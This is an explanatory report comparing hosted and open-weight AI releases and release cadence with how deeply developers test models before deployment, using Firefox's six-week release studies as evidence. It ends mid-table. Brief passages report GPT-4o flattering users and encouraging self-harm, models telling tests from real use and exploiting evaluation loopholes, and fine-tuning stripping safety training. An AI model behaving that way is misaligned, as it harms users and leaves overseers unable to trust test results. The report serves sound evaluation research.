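# Release model, release cadence and the depth of safety evaluation before deployment

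## What are release model, release cadence and evaluation depth?

A developer's release model is how it makes an AI model available. Some companies run the model on their own servers and sell access to it, while others publish it for anyone to download. Release cadence is how often a developer ships a new or updated model, which can be every few weeks or only after many months. AI companies test their models for dangerous behaviour before release, some far more thoroughly than others, and evaluation depth is how thorough that testing is. Whether release model or cadence affects evaluation depth depends largely on what a company can still do about a fault after release.

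### Weights, and what a developer can do after release

A trained AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. These are the mathematical parameters that let the model process inputs and generate outputs (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but anyone who has the weights can run it with suitable hardware and software, without the developer's help. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and offers the model only through its own service. Many people call open-weight models "open source", although most releases leave out the training data or the full code (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*).

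With a hosted model, every request passes through the developer's computers. The developer can therefore filter inputs and outputs, watch for patterns of misuse, check who its customers are and close accounts. These measures are called service-level safeguards. The developer can also patch the model for everyone at once or withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month. It could publish a corrected version, but it could not make anyone switch.

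Sites that host downloads, such as Hugging Face, can remove a model, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a real barrier to casual misuse. Removal doesn't affect copies that people have already saved. Service-level safeguards don't protect those copies either, because they run on servers that the downloader doesn't use. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, remains in the downloaded weights, but a user can undo much of it by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document by the Chinese AI developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, that a small number of harmful examples can be enough. They call weight release one-directional because a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back.

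Hosting a model only partly protects against harm. Some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models, and Tse and colleagues note that this can override safeguards too. Withdrawing a hosted model doesn't undo harm its answers have already caused, but it does let the developer stop the harm from continuing.

### Between hosted and downloadable

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or through an API (an interface that lets other programs send requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open. Three arrangements in the middle of that range make it harder to compare open-weight and closed developers.

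A developer can host a model first and publish its weights later. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a procedure in which the developer gives trusted partners or the public access through an API, looks for dangerous features, perhaps does more safety training, and publishes the weights only if it is confident that the risk is minimal. Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3. It presented the model without the weights on 14 August 2026 and published them on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). It had set the release date in advance. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners had access in controlled environments between the two dates, while the company tested and strengthened its safeguards. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people used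 or modified the model once the weights were public.

Under restricted access, by contrast, the developer keeps the weights and also chooses the users. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to build sophisticated cyberattack tools on its own. The company gave trusted cyber defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

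Frequent small updates to a hosted model are harder to classify, because it is not obvious which of them count as releases. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an outside assessment can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers adjust the model, the software around it and the tools it can use. Version numbers are a poor guide to how much has changed. Z.ai states in the model card for *GLM-5.3* that the model has the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that every gain came from later training. Its score on ExploitBench, a test of developing attacks on real software flaws, nonetheless rose from 24.4 to 54.4. Anyone relying on the older model's test results would have badly underestimated this ability in the newer one. Tse and colleagues recommend testing the affected parts again after any material change in training data, later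 training methods, architecture, tools or release mode. Under that rule, publishing the weights of a hosted model is a reason to re-test even if the weights are unchanged.

### What developers test before release

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The usual form is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A more expensive form is the uplift study, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as internet search.

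Tests for misaligned behaviour measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Testers may set up a situation in which deceiving the user or getting round an instruction would help the model finish its task, and count how often the model does either. Bengio and colleagues report that such testing has become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

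Testers also attack the safeguards with prompts written to get past a refusal or a filter. The results affect how to interpret capability scores, because a model that refuses every question about pathogens will do badly on a biology benchmark even if it knows the answers. A low score is reassuring only if the testers have ruled out refusals as the cause.

Developers publish results like these in a model card, also called a system card, which describes a model's technical details, intended uses and performance in tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) found no widely used standard for what a card should contain about dangerous capabilities, and little consistency between cards. It proposed a standard that initially covers only chemical and biological benchmarks.

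### Six measures of evaluation depth

"Thorough" is too vague a word to compare companies with. Six things that an outsider can at least ask about make it more exact.

1. Risk domains covered. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI offers a convenient list. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives its four domains as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation.

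2. Strength of elicitation, meaning the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. They can give it more computing time, better tools, better prompts or extra training, all of which the Code mentions, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The strongest tests include a version of the model that does not refuse. For open-weight models Tse and colleagues set the bar at whatever a well-resourced user could extract by fine-tuning, since ordinary prompting gives only a lower bound on the worst case.

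3. Calendar time and staff effort. A fortnight's work by three people is not a fortnight's work by fifty. McCaslin and colleagues would also have developers state how long they had to interpret the results before deployment, which is a different quantity from how long the tests ran.

4. Whether the version tested is the version released. A developer may test a snapshot saved partway through training and then go on training. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes the question of whether reported results come from a version other than the released one.

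5. Outside testers and their access. Access can mean sending prompts as any customer would, or it can extend to the weights and internal records. Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems that developers then dealt with before release. They add that developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use private information.

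6. Detail reported. McCaslin and colleagues' checklist covers, among other things, the exact version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and a comparison with human performance.

Depth here means how much effort an evaluation takes and how much it covers. A deep evaluation can still reach a wrong answer or miss something that users find in a week.

A developer can do well on some of the six items and badly on others, as an invented case shows. A company called Larkfield is about to release a hosted model. Its biologists spend eight weeks on biological weapons tests, using a version that does not refuse requests, and they give an outside laboratory full access to the weights. Larkfield runs no cyber tests. Three days before launch, its engineers train the model further on new programming data, and nobody repeats the earlier tests. Larkfield does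 very well on elicitation, time and outside access, but badly on domains covered and on the match between tested and released versions. If its card then gives forty pages to the biology tests, it does well on detail too, and a reader who judged depth by the card's length would be impressed. It is better to compare developers item by item than to give each a single score, because a single score would require someone to decide how many weeks of biology testing make up for one missing cyber test.

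### Testing done and testing reported

Five of the six items concern what happened inside the company. The other, detail reported, concerns what the company published about it, and outsiders mostly have to infer the rest from that. If a card gives a test result, somebody ran the test, unless the developer is lying, but a missing result doesn't show that the test was skipped, because the developer may have run it and withheld the result.

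Developers can have good reasons to withhold a result. McCaslin and colleagues point out that details of a weapons-related test could help someone misuse a model. They advise developers to leave such details out, show them to an independent body and print that body's statement in the model's card. Brundage and colleagues accept that many facts relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential. Developers can also withhold results for worse reasons. They may publish only the flattering results, which researchers call the file-drawer problem, or only scores obtained with the safeguards switched on, which make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them.

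When a model card lacks results for a safety test, the developer may have skipped the test or may have run it without publishing the results. GLM-5.3 is an example. Z.ai said it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation before publishing the weights because of the model's cyber abilities, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report. Z.ai's model card gives scores for coding, agent tasks, and finding and exploiting software flaws, with time limits and settings in the notes. It gives no results from tests of the safeguards, so readers can't tell from the card whether Z.ai tested them or spent the two weeks on something else.

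The testing a company reports in its card is, at best, a minimum for what it did. If one group of developers publishes shorter cards than another, the difference may come partly from how much they test and partly from how much they publish. Counting the results in the cards cannot show how much comes from each.

### Two hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that a developer who cannot recall a release has reason to test more. A company that hosts its model can let early users find the remaining faults and then repair them, while a company that publishes weights has to find faults before release or leave them in circulation. Tse and colleagues apply this reasoning to capability thresholds, arguing that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a model behind a controlled service. How much extra testing is justified depends on what it could reveal and on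 the drawbacks of delay.

The second hypothesis is that a developer has reason to test less if it releases models often or bears less of the harm they later cause. Frequent launches leave less time for testing before each one. Bengio and colleagues observe that a company that delays a release to run more tests risks losing market share to a less cautious rival, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. Much of the harm from a faulty model also falls on people who are neither its maker nor its customers, so the maker has less reason to pay to prevent it.

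The two hypotheses can apply to the same company and imply opposite results. Publishing weights makes a mistake permanent, but it also shifts much of the risk management to downstream users, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge. The risk of a permanent mistake gives a developer a strong motive to test only if it expects to suffer for the mistake through lawsuits, regulation or lost reputation. The effect of cadence can also depend on whether testing is measured per year or per release. A company that ships small changes every fortnight might run a short set of automatic tests each time and do more testing over a year than a company with one annual launch, but less before any single release.

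Both hypotheses are about reasons to test, and a company may have a reason to test but not act on it. A gap between open-weight and closed developers could also have another cause. Tse and colleagues recommend lighter testing for open-weight models well below the frontier, the level of the most capable existing systems, because such models add little to what people can already do (an addition usually called marginal risk). A developer might therefore reasonably publish its models' weights and test them lightly because the models are weak.

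## Do users meet more defects when software is released faster?

If frequent releases leave too little time for testing, users should meet more faults. Researchers have looked for this effect in ordinary software, including Mozilla's Firefox browser, which went from about one major version a year to one every six weeks in 2011. Users do not seem to have met clearly more faults after the change, although crashes came sooner after they opened the browser. Most of the evidence comes from Firefox, and Mozilla could limit the damage from a bad release in ways that some AI developers cannot.

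A post-release defect is a fault discovered after a product has reached its users. Most of these studies use the term "post-release bug".

### Firefox's move to a six-week cycle

Firefox 4 came out in March 2011, 425 days after Firefox 3.6. Firefox 5 followed after 91 days and Firefox 6 after another 56, and from then on a new version appeared every 42 days. Khomh, Adams and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding the impact of rapid releases on software quality*, give these dates and attribute the change partly to competition from Google's Chrome, which already released new versions quickly and was drawing users away.

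Mozilla also changed how new code reached the public. Its *New Channels for Firefox Rapid Releases* announced an extra test channel called Aurora. A new feature now went first into Nightly, a version rebuilt every night for developers and enthusiasts, then into Aurora, then Beta, and finally the version that most people use. It normally spent six weeks in each test channel. Each step opened the code to roughly ten times as many people, from an estimated 100,000 on Nightly to a million on Aurora, ten million on Beta and more than 100 million on the finished version. A Mozilla quality engineer gave Khomh and colleagues much lower figures of 25,000 for Nightly and 1.2 million for Beta.

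A new version therefore came out every six weeks, but each took at least eighteen weeks to reach release because four versions were moving through the channels at once. Mozilla had shortened the time between releases far more than the time each version spent in testing. VentureBeat's *Mozilla kills Firefox Aurora channel* (2017) reports that Mozilla later dropped Aurora, after six years, because it had disappointed as a first stage for stabilising new code.

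Mozilla's staff argued that the new, faster release schedule would also make Firefox better. In *Rapidity*, Nightingale, the director of Firefox engineering, describes engineers removing code they did not fully understand and waiting for "the next train", whereas missing a release under the old schedule could mean waiting a year. *Rapid releases and security*, a blog post from inside Mozilla, says that developers felt less pressure to push in half-finished features before a deadline and that security reviews could happen earlier.

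### Crashes and bugs before and after the change

*Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2012) compared Firefox versions from before and after the switch to a six-week release cycle. The 2014 paper added an analysis of the code and the opinions of two Mozilla quality engineers. Both papers cover crash reports for versions released between January 2010 and December 2011. The long-cycle versions were Firefox 3.6 and 4, with 23 minor updates between them, and the six-week versions were Firefox 5 to 9, with six minor updates.

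The data came from Firefox crash reports and Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker. When Firefox crashes, a built-in tool sends Mozilla a report that includes the version and how long the browser had been running. Mozilla's testers group similar crashes and file bugs in Bugzilla for the most common ones. The researchers counted only bugs that testers had linked to crashes.

A version that people use for a year will collect more bug reports than one they use for six weeks, even if the two are equally good. Khomh and colleagues therefore divided the number of bugs reported after each release by the number of days until the next release. They also measured the number of crash reports on a typical day and the median uptime, or how long the browser had typically been running when it crashed. They compared the two groups with a Wilcoxon rank sum test, ranking all the values together to see whether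 one group tended to rank higher. The test gives a p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups were alike. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

| Measure | Long cycle | Six-week cycle | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported per day after release | similar | similar | 0.3 |
| Crash reports per day (median) | similar | similar | 0.73 |
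| Uptime before a crash (median) | about 660 seconds | about 360 seconds | 0.000006 |
| Time to fix a post-release bug (median) | 16 days | 6 days | 0.00000005 |
| Share of bugs found in testing that developers fixed | higher | lower | 0.003 |

An equal number of bugs per day means fewer bugs per version on the faster cycle, because each version was current for less time. Someone who always installed the latest Firefox would have encountered new bugs at about the same rate on either release cycle.

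The crash counts varied more than the table shows. Some long-cycle versions produced up to 200,000 crash reports a day and others barely 10,000, while the six-week versions clustered around 125,000 or 50,000. Developers fixed post-release bugs much faster on the short cycle, and Khomh and colleagues found in 2012 that this was also true of high-priority bugs alone. But developers fixed less than half of the reported post-release bugs in every six-week version, compared with at least half in almost every long-cycle version.

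### Why the measures point in different directions

A bug count includes each distinct fault once, however many people it affects. A crash count includes every crash, so it depends on how many people use the browser. Uptime depends on when the crashes happen. A single fault that crashes Firefox as it opens adds one to the bug count, but it can sharply lower median uptime if enough people run into it.

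Uptime also leaves out every session that ended normally, so it can fall when the software gets better. Suppose a browser crashes five times in a week, after 2, 5, 10, 60 and 90 minutes of use, so the median uptime is 10 minutes. If the developers fix a memory fault that caused the crashes at 60 and 90 minutes, the median drops to 5 minutes, even though the user now has fewer crashes. Crash reports per day did not clearly fall in Firefox, so this effect is unlikely to fully explain its drop in uptime.

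The two Mozilla engineers offered other explanations. One pointed out that the large drop in uptime came around the release of Firefox 4, which Mozilla had built on the long cycle and which included big changes unrelated to release speed. If those changes explain the drop, the earlier crashes are weak evidence about the effect of cadence. The other engineer suspected that most of the remaining bugs appeared when developers merged side projects into the main code. Mozilla had about 30 of these projects under way at any one time.

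The six-day median for fixes has a similar weakness, because it includes only bugs that developers fixed. One engineer said that hard bugs used to fall within the same year-long cycle as easy ones but now got pushed to later releases. Leaving them out lowers the median. The crash data also ended a day after Firefox 9 came out, so slow fixes to the newest versions had little time to appear. Developers probably did respond faster, but by less than the drop from 16 days to 6 implies.

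### When fixes reached users

Khomh and colleagues measured the time only until a developer marked a bug as fixed, but users had to wait until Mozilla released a version containing the fix. *The Impact of Rapid Release Cycles on the Integration Delay* (da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues, 2017) examines this extra wait for 72,114 bug reports and feature requests from Firefox 1.0 to 27. On the six-week cycle, developers took a median of 11 days to assign and fix an issue, compared with 19 before. Mozilla then took 104 days to release the finished fix, compared with 54 before. The total time from report to release was practically the same.

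Mozilla had always shipped minor updates between major versions, and these brought urgent fixes to users in a median of 25 days. With minor updates included, the typical gap between releases was 40 days under the old system and 42 under the new one. Users of the old Firefox waited a long time for new features but not for urgent fixes. The six-week versions delivered fixes sooner than the old major versions did on their own.

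The 104-day wait is not much shorter than the eighteen weeks that a change could spend in the test channels, so much of it was probably testing time. Waits also became more predictable, typically differing from the median by 17 days on the new cycle, compared with 64 on the old one. Of 14 Firefox contributors who answered whether the longer wait matched their experience, six said it did and five said it did not, though one of the five later said he had misunderstood.

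Some evidence suggests that quick fixes were not always good. Da Costa and colleagues cite work by Souza and colleagues, who found that after the change the number of bugs developers had to reopen rose by 7%, and developers withdrew more of their code changes. Souza and colleagues thought the withdrawals might reflect a new habit at Mozilla of removing doubtful code early, which would make them a sign of caution as much as haste.

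### Security vulnerabilities

Crashes are a poor guide to security, because a flaw that lets an attacker take over a computer may never crash anything. *Moving Targets* (Clark, Collis and colleagues, 2014) examined the vulnerabilities that Mozilla had disclosed in Firefox 5 to 20. Since January 2012 Mozilla had also offered an Extended Support Release for organisations that could not keep up with a new version every six weeks. It maintained each of these releases for about a year and changed little except to fix security flaws. This allowed an unusually direct comparison, because both editions started from the same code and were available at the same time.

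Over the same period, 465 known vulnerabilities affected the rapid edition, including all 420 that affected the slow one. Each rapid version added about 290,000 lines of code on average, compared with 4,700 for an update to the slow edition, so the difference in vulnerabilities was far smaller than the difference in new code would suggest. About 90% of the vulnerabilities were in older code that the two editions shared.

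Mozilla's vulnerability disclosures rose by more than a third after it moved to rapid release, from an average of 22 every six weeks in the two years before the change to 30 afterwards. Clark and colleagues do not regard this as a substantial rise caused by rapid release, because the number varied between 0 and 76 per period and most of the flaws were in old code. People may have searched harder for flaws, but the figures cannot rule out that the software became less secure.

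Clark and colleagues also suggest that releasing faster can protect software. Of the 617 vulnerabilities disclosed since the switch to rapid releases, only 16% originated in code from the rapid versions, and fewer than half of those were disclosed while the version that introduced them was still current. The researchers think attackers need time to learn unfamiliar code and that frequent changes force them to start again. They call the quiet period after a release a honeymoon. However, a disclosure date shows only when somebody reported a flaw, and an undiscovered flaw stays in later versions until developers rewrite or remove the code around it. The low count for new code could mean that the code was safer, or only that people had not yet looked at it closely.

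### Other projects

Eclipse, a set of tools for writing software, switched from yearly to quarterly releases in 2018. *On the impact of release policies on bug handling activity* (Abou Khalil, Constantinou and colleagues, 2021) compared seven yearly releases with seven quarterly ones, using more than 36,000 bug reports. Over time, developers fixed a growing share of bugs, testers reported fewer bugs before each release, and the work became more evenly spread before and after releases. These improvements began before the switch and continued after it, so they are only weak evidence that faster releases helped, but they are evidence against the switch having done obvious harm. Eclipse's new cycle was still twice as long as Firefox's.

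Abou Khalil and colleagues also describe a study of 6,003 mobile apps on Google Play. Apps that had moved from long gaps between releases to short ones had the highest median user ratings, and apps that had always had long gaps had the lowest. Ratings reflect what users experience more closely than bug trackers do, but they also reflect new features, and a successful app can afford more developers and so release more often.

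Older comparisons give mixed results. Khomh and colleagues cite a study by Baysal and colleagues in which developers of Firefox, which then had a slow release cycle, typically fixed bugs 16 days sooner than developers of the fast-releasing Chrome. The difference was not statistically significant, and the browsers differ in many other ways. Khomh and colleagues also cite Escrow.com, which cut its defects by 70% after moving to two-week cycles. The company reorganised its teams and adopted several other new practices at the same time, so it is unclear how much the shorter cycle contributed.

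### How far the Firefox results can be trusted

The before-and-after studies could not compare Firefox with a version that kept the old schedule but was otherwise changed in the same ways. The average number of people working on the code each month also rose from 145 to 227, Firefox 4 brought a redesigned interface, and Mozilla started projects to reduce memory use and crashes. Khomh and colleagues tried to account for such changes with a statistical model that estimated how much of the variation between versions was associated with each factor. Cycle length and development time mattered more than the size or complexity of the code, and they concluded that the release model was the important factor. But nearly all the long-cycle versions came before the six-week ones, so the model cannot fully separate the effect of cycle length from the effects of other changes in 2011.

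The comparison of the rapid and slow editions avoids some of this because both existed at once. But the slow edition was not a fully independent control. Mozilla made each new Extended Support Release from the then-current rapid version, so the slow edition contained code that developers had written on the fast schedule.

Khomh and colleagues measured bugs per day without adjusting for the number of users, and more users will usually report more bugs. People also began to update sooner. Firefox 7 accounted for half of all crash reports four weeks after its release, while Firefox 4 had taken nine weeks. During testing, the average number of bugs reported per day rose from 2.6 to 10.7, but the median rose only from 1.6 to 1.8, so a few test versions with many bug reports probably account for most of the increase. One of the engineers thought Mozilla might simply have had more beta users.

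The way the researchers counted bugs also favours the newer versions. When the same kind of crash occurred in several versions, they assigned its bugs to the oldest one, so a fault that appeared in Firefox 4 and still troubled users of Firefox 7 counted against Firefox 4. This makes sense for finding out who introduced a fault, but it undercounts the faults that users of later versions met.

Counting bugs also gives every bug the same weight. Restricting the count to bugs linked to crashes removed many trivial ones, such as a misplaced button, but also some serious ones, because a browser can leak a password without crashing. If rapid release had made bugs more severe without changing their number, the main result would have looked the same.

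A p-value of 0.3 does not mean that two groups are equal. The researchers had 25 versions from the long cycle and 11 from the short one, with large differences within each group, so they could easily have missed a moderate increase in bugs, though a very large one would have been harder to miss. It is reasonable to conclude that cutting the cycle from a year to six weeks did not expose Firefox users to a very large increase in bugs, but a smaller increase remains possible.

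### What made fast releases tolerable, and which AI models have it

A Firefox version contained hundreds of thousands of new lines of code, but Mozilla added them as individual features and fixes, and a developer could switch off a feature that caused trouble without affecting most of the others. AI models, hosted or downloadable, are much harder to correct this way. Further training adjusts many weights together, so a developer cannot simply remove one new behaviour and leave the rest exactly as it was. GLM-5.3 scored much higher than its predecessor at attacking software flaws, though both were built on the same base, which shows how much a modest-looking update can change. A hosted service does have some separable parts, such as filters and the tools the model may use. Its developer can change these or return to the previous model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but can do neither for downloaded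 copies.

New Firefox code also reached the public in stages. A company that hosts its model can similarly release it to its own staff, then to trusted customers, then to everyone, and stop if something goes wrong. An open-weight developer can stage access only until it publishes the weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

Staging worked well for Mozilla partly because crashes are easy to detect and Firefox reported them automatically. One of the engineers told Khomh and colleagues that rapid release would have been impossible without a large population of testers, and advised small projects to check whether they could get enough testing in a short cycle. When an AI model helps someone plan an attack, there is no crash to trigger a report, and that person has no reason to report it. A company that hosts the model can search its records for misuse, but it has no records of how downloaded copies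 are used.

Mozilla could also repair faults quickly. Mozilla's *Rapidly Leveling up Firefox Security* describes how its staff fixed a flaw revealed at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, in less than 21 hours, and Mozilla (2025) reports an equally rapid response at the following year's contest. However, *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* (2017), a study of urgent Firefox patches, warns that such patches can introduce new faults. Among AI developers, only those that host their models can deliver fixes this quickly, because people who have downloaded weights need not switch to a corrected version.

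Khomh and colleagues found that almost 20% of Firefox users also stayed on an outdated version for a very long time. Many were companies that could not check each new release quickly enough. Most people who use a browser still want its security flaws fixed, whereas someone who downloads a model to misuse it will prefer to keep the version with the weakest safeguards. Clark and colleagues think Firefox's frequent releases made attackers start again, but an attacker who has downloaded a model can study the same file for years, however often new versions are released.

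## What happens to testing when release cycles shorten?

When Mozilla began releasing Firefox every six weeks, its testers ran more tests each day but checked fewer different things in each version. Users did not clearly encounter more bugs, but Mozilla had also changed its testing by dropping many manual tests, relying more on paid testers and concentrating on the features most likely to break. Tests that take longer than a release cycle, including some that AI developers use, are the hardest to keep.

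### What Mozilla's testers did

*On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (Mäntylä, Khomh and colleagues, 2013) provides the most detailed evidence, from an analysis of 312,502 runs of 1,547 test cases. Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues published a longer version under the same title in 2015, with more measurements and a literature review. The data came from Litmus, a database of written test instructions that Mozilla's staff and volunteers followed. In one test, they had to visit two websites, click Back twice and Forward twice, and check that the browser moved through its history correctly. About 10% of the test cases were automated.

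The records run from June 2006 to June 2012 and cover five major versions on the old schedule and nine on the six-week schedule. With Mozilla's many alphas, betas and minor updates included, the typical gap between releases fell from 26 days to 7. The researchers divided most of their counts by the length of each release in days to compare long releases with short ones.

| Measure | Old schedule | Six-week schedule |
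|---|---|---|
| Test runs per major version | mostly 35,000–50,000 | usually under 9,000 |
| Distinct test cases per major version | up to almost 1,100 | 270, falling to 100 |
| Operating systems per major version | 12–17 | mostly 9 |
| Test runs per day (median) | 51 | 127 |
| Distinct test cases per day (median) | 10.7 | 14.0 (no significant difference) |
| Testers per day (median) | 1.7 | 1.0 |
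| Builds tested per day (median) | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Operating systems per day (median) | 0.27 | 1.29 |

A build is a working copy of the browser made from the code at a given moment. Testers covered fewer builds per day after release cycles shortened, but each build contained more new code.

The number of operating systems tested per version fell while the number per day more than quadrupled, because shorter releases have fewer days to divide by. Nine operating systems in a seven-day release come to 1.29 a day, and a 26-day release would have to cover 33 to match that. The daily figures therefore make testing of short releases look broader than it was. The totals make it look narrower by comparison, because Mozilla kept testing minor updates to the old versions long after their main release.

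### Breadth and depth

Breadth is the number of different things testers check, such as features, languages and operating systems. Mäntylä and colleagues use "depth" in a narrow sense, to mean how closely testers examine each one. The depth of an AI model's evaluation includes both. Testing for more kinds of risk adds breadth, while spending longer on one risk or trying harder to bring out a dangerous ability adds depth in the narrow sense.

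Firefox's manual testing became narrower when its release cycle shortened. Testers ran almost 1,100 different test cases on Firefox 4, but only 270 on Firefox 5 and about 100 on Firefox 12. A Mozilla quality engineer told the researchers by email that his team had to "cut the fat" to survive the shorter schedule. The team kept a fixed set of tests for areas that often broke, such as the Flash plugin, and a changing set for high-risk features and faults that had recently forced emergency updates. It paid less attention to older features and systems.

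The engineer considered this narrow focus the greatest strength of rapid release, because testers could examine a few areas thoroughly. The figures partly support him. Testers seem to have run each test about nine times on the new schedule and five times on the old one, based on the median number of runs divided by the median number of distinct tests. But repeating a test adds only limited depth. Running the Back-button test on more operating systems can show whether the button works on them, but not what happens when a user does something the instructions leave out.

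The set of tests also varied less from one release to the next. The researchers measured the overlap between consecutive releases on a scale where 1 means identical sets of tests and 0 means no more overlap than chance would produce. The median rose from 0.77 to 0.98. Testers used virtually the same set for Firefox 11 and Firefox 12. This is hard to reconcile with the engineer's estimate that about 80% of the tests were for features specific to each version, though he called it a wild guess.

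Some of the lost breadth had moved into automated testing, which Litmus mostly did not record. After the switch, people tested almost only the US English version by hand, but the engineer said that Mozilla now covered more languages because it had automated those checks. Under the old schedule, testers ran basic checks every week, more complex tests for each beta, and, just before a main release, deep tests that were hard to set up. Mozilla automated all the basic checks and many of the beta tests when it changed schedule. The drop in manual tests therefore overstates the loss of breadth, at least for tests that can be automated.

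### Steadier testing with fewer volunteers

Testing at Mozilla became more continuous on the six-week cycle. The number of test runs still peaked before major versions, at about the same level as before, but testers ran many more tests between peaks. The engineer explained that deadlines used to follow one another and now ran in parallel, because several versions were being tested at once. He also warned that testing may not have stopped during the quietest periods in the old records, because Mozilla's staff used early versions every day in their own work.

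Within each release, however, testing moved closer to the deadline. The average test run came with 20% of the release period left, compared with 36% before cycles shortened. For releases of typical length, that is roughly a day and a half before release instead of nine days. The engineer could not confirm this change and thought deadlines had always driven testing.

The number of different testers recorded in Litmus fell from 6,010 for the old versions to 105 for the rapid ones. Firefox 4 alone had about 1,900, while Firefox 10, the most heavily tested rapid version, had 34. A typical tester's workload rose from 35 test runs a day to 120. Mozilla kept its core team about the same size and nearly doubled the number of contractors. The engineer considered the greatest weakness of rapid release to be that it made a large community of testers who resembled Firefox's users harder to build. Mozilla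 often heard about problems only after release, so the first people to use a new version were in effect testing it.

### How much the shorter cycle explains

Other Mozilla projects were competing for volunteers at the time, and Firefox itself was changing. Mäntylä and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure how strongly two things vary together after accounting for other factors. They used these to compare the effects of the six-week policy, the length of each release and the release date, which they treated as a rough measure of the project's growth.

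Shorter releases had more test runs per day (a correlation of −0.41 with release length), while the six-week policy itself had almost no association with test runs (0.03). Distinct tests per day had a correlation of −0.59 with release length and −0.23 with the policy. Testers per day followed the same pattern. The date had almost no association with any of the three measures. The researchers concluded that short releases explained the extra test runs, but that Mozilla must also have changed how it tested, because it used fewer distinct tests and testers than release length alone would predict.

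The association with release length is partly arithmetic, because dividing a count by that length gives a larger result for shorter releases even if testers do the same work. As with the crash studies, other changes at Mozilla in 2011 may also explain some of the difference.

Later changes at Mozilla were instead followed by more testing per day. *Understanding the Impact of Release Policies on Software Development Processes* (Abou Khalil, 2021) examined 299,416 manual test runs from November 2016 to November 2020, when Mozilla dropped the Aurora test channel and later moved from a six-week to a four-week cycle. Tests per day almost doubled after each change, and the median number of testers per day rose from 3 to 6.5 and then to 12. Distinct tests per day also increased, but test runs per version levelled off under the four-week cycle.

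Removing Aurora did not change the six-week interval between releases, yet testing grew about as much then as it did after the interval shortened. Something else, such as a larger budget, was probably increasing Mozilla's testing effort. A developer that hires enough testers can evidently shorten its cycle without testing each version less. Eclipse developers, by contrast, told Abou Khalil that people did less beta testing after Eclipse moved from yearly to quarterly releases, partly because each cycle had three test versions instead of seven.

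### Why shorter cycles squeeze some tests more than others

A full round of testing takes about the same amount of work however much has changed since the last release. If a round takes 20 person-days, a company that releases once a year needs 20 person-days of testing a year, and one that releases every six weeks needs almost 175. Mäntylä and colleagues suggest that this is why testing per day rose as release cycles got shorter, since even a small release needed a standard set of regression tests, which check that existing features still work. They also suggest that testing rose because many of the shortest releases were urgent repairs, which needed careful checking because millions of people would install them.

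A company that can't pay for the extra work has to choose which tests to keep. Regression tests for areas that often break are an obvious choice, since they are easy to repeat and have found faults before. About 98% of the test runs in Litmus passed, so Mozilla could drop many tests without missing a failure they would have caught. But a selection based on past faults may miss a new kind of fault in an area that nobody is still checking.

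Automating a test takes work up front but saves effort on every run, so it becomes worthwhile sooner when releases are frequent. But the computer has to be able to recognise a failure. In their literature review, Mäntylä and colleagues describe an Indian company that automated tests of its software's screens and buttons, then had to pay people to watch them run because the tools could not reliably tell when a test had failed. In one survey they cite, only 6% of respondents agreed that automation could fully replace manual testing.

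The review covers 24 papers from systematic searches and about as many found in other ways. It links rapid release with quicker feedback and more attention to quality, but also with time pressure and less thorough testing of different configurations. Petersen and Wohlin, for example, found that earlier and more continuous testing missed fewer faults, but that test cycles were often too short for extensive testing of qualities such as performance. Much of the other evidence is opinion from interviews and surveys, and many companies changed several practices at once.

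Some tests are slow no matter how many people work on them. The review describes software for the US Department of Defense that had to pass three phases of outside testing, which could take nine months. The contractor reduced the delay without shortening these tests by starting them at the same time as its own.

### An example with three tests

Suppose a company has an automated test that takes two days, a manual test that takes two weeks, and an endurance test that takes two months. It can run all three at once, but it must finish writing the version first, and both the writing and the testing must fit into one release cycle.

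| Release cycle | Two-day test | Two-week test | Two-month test | Days left for writing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
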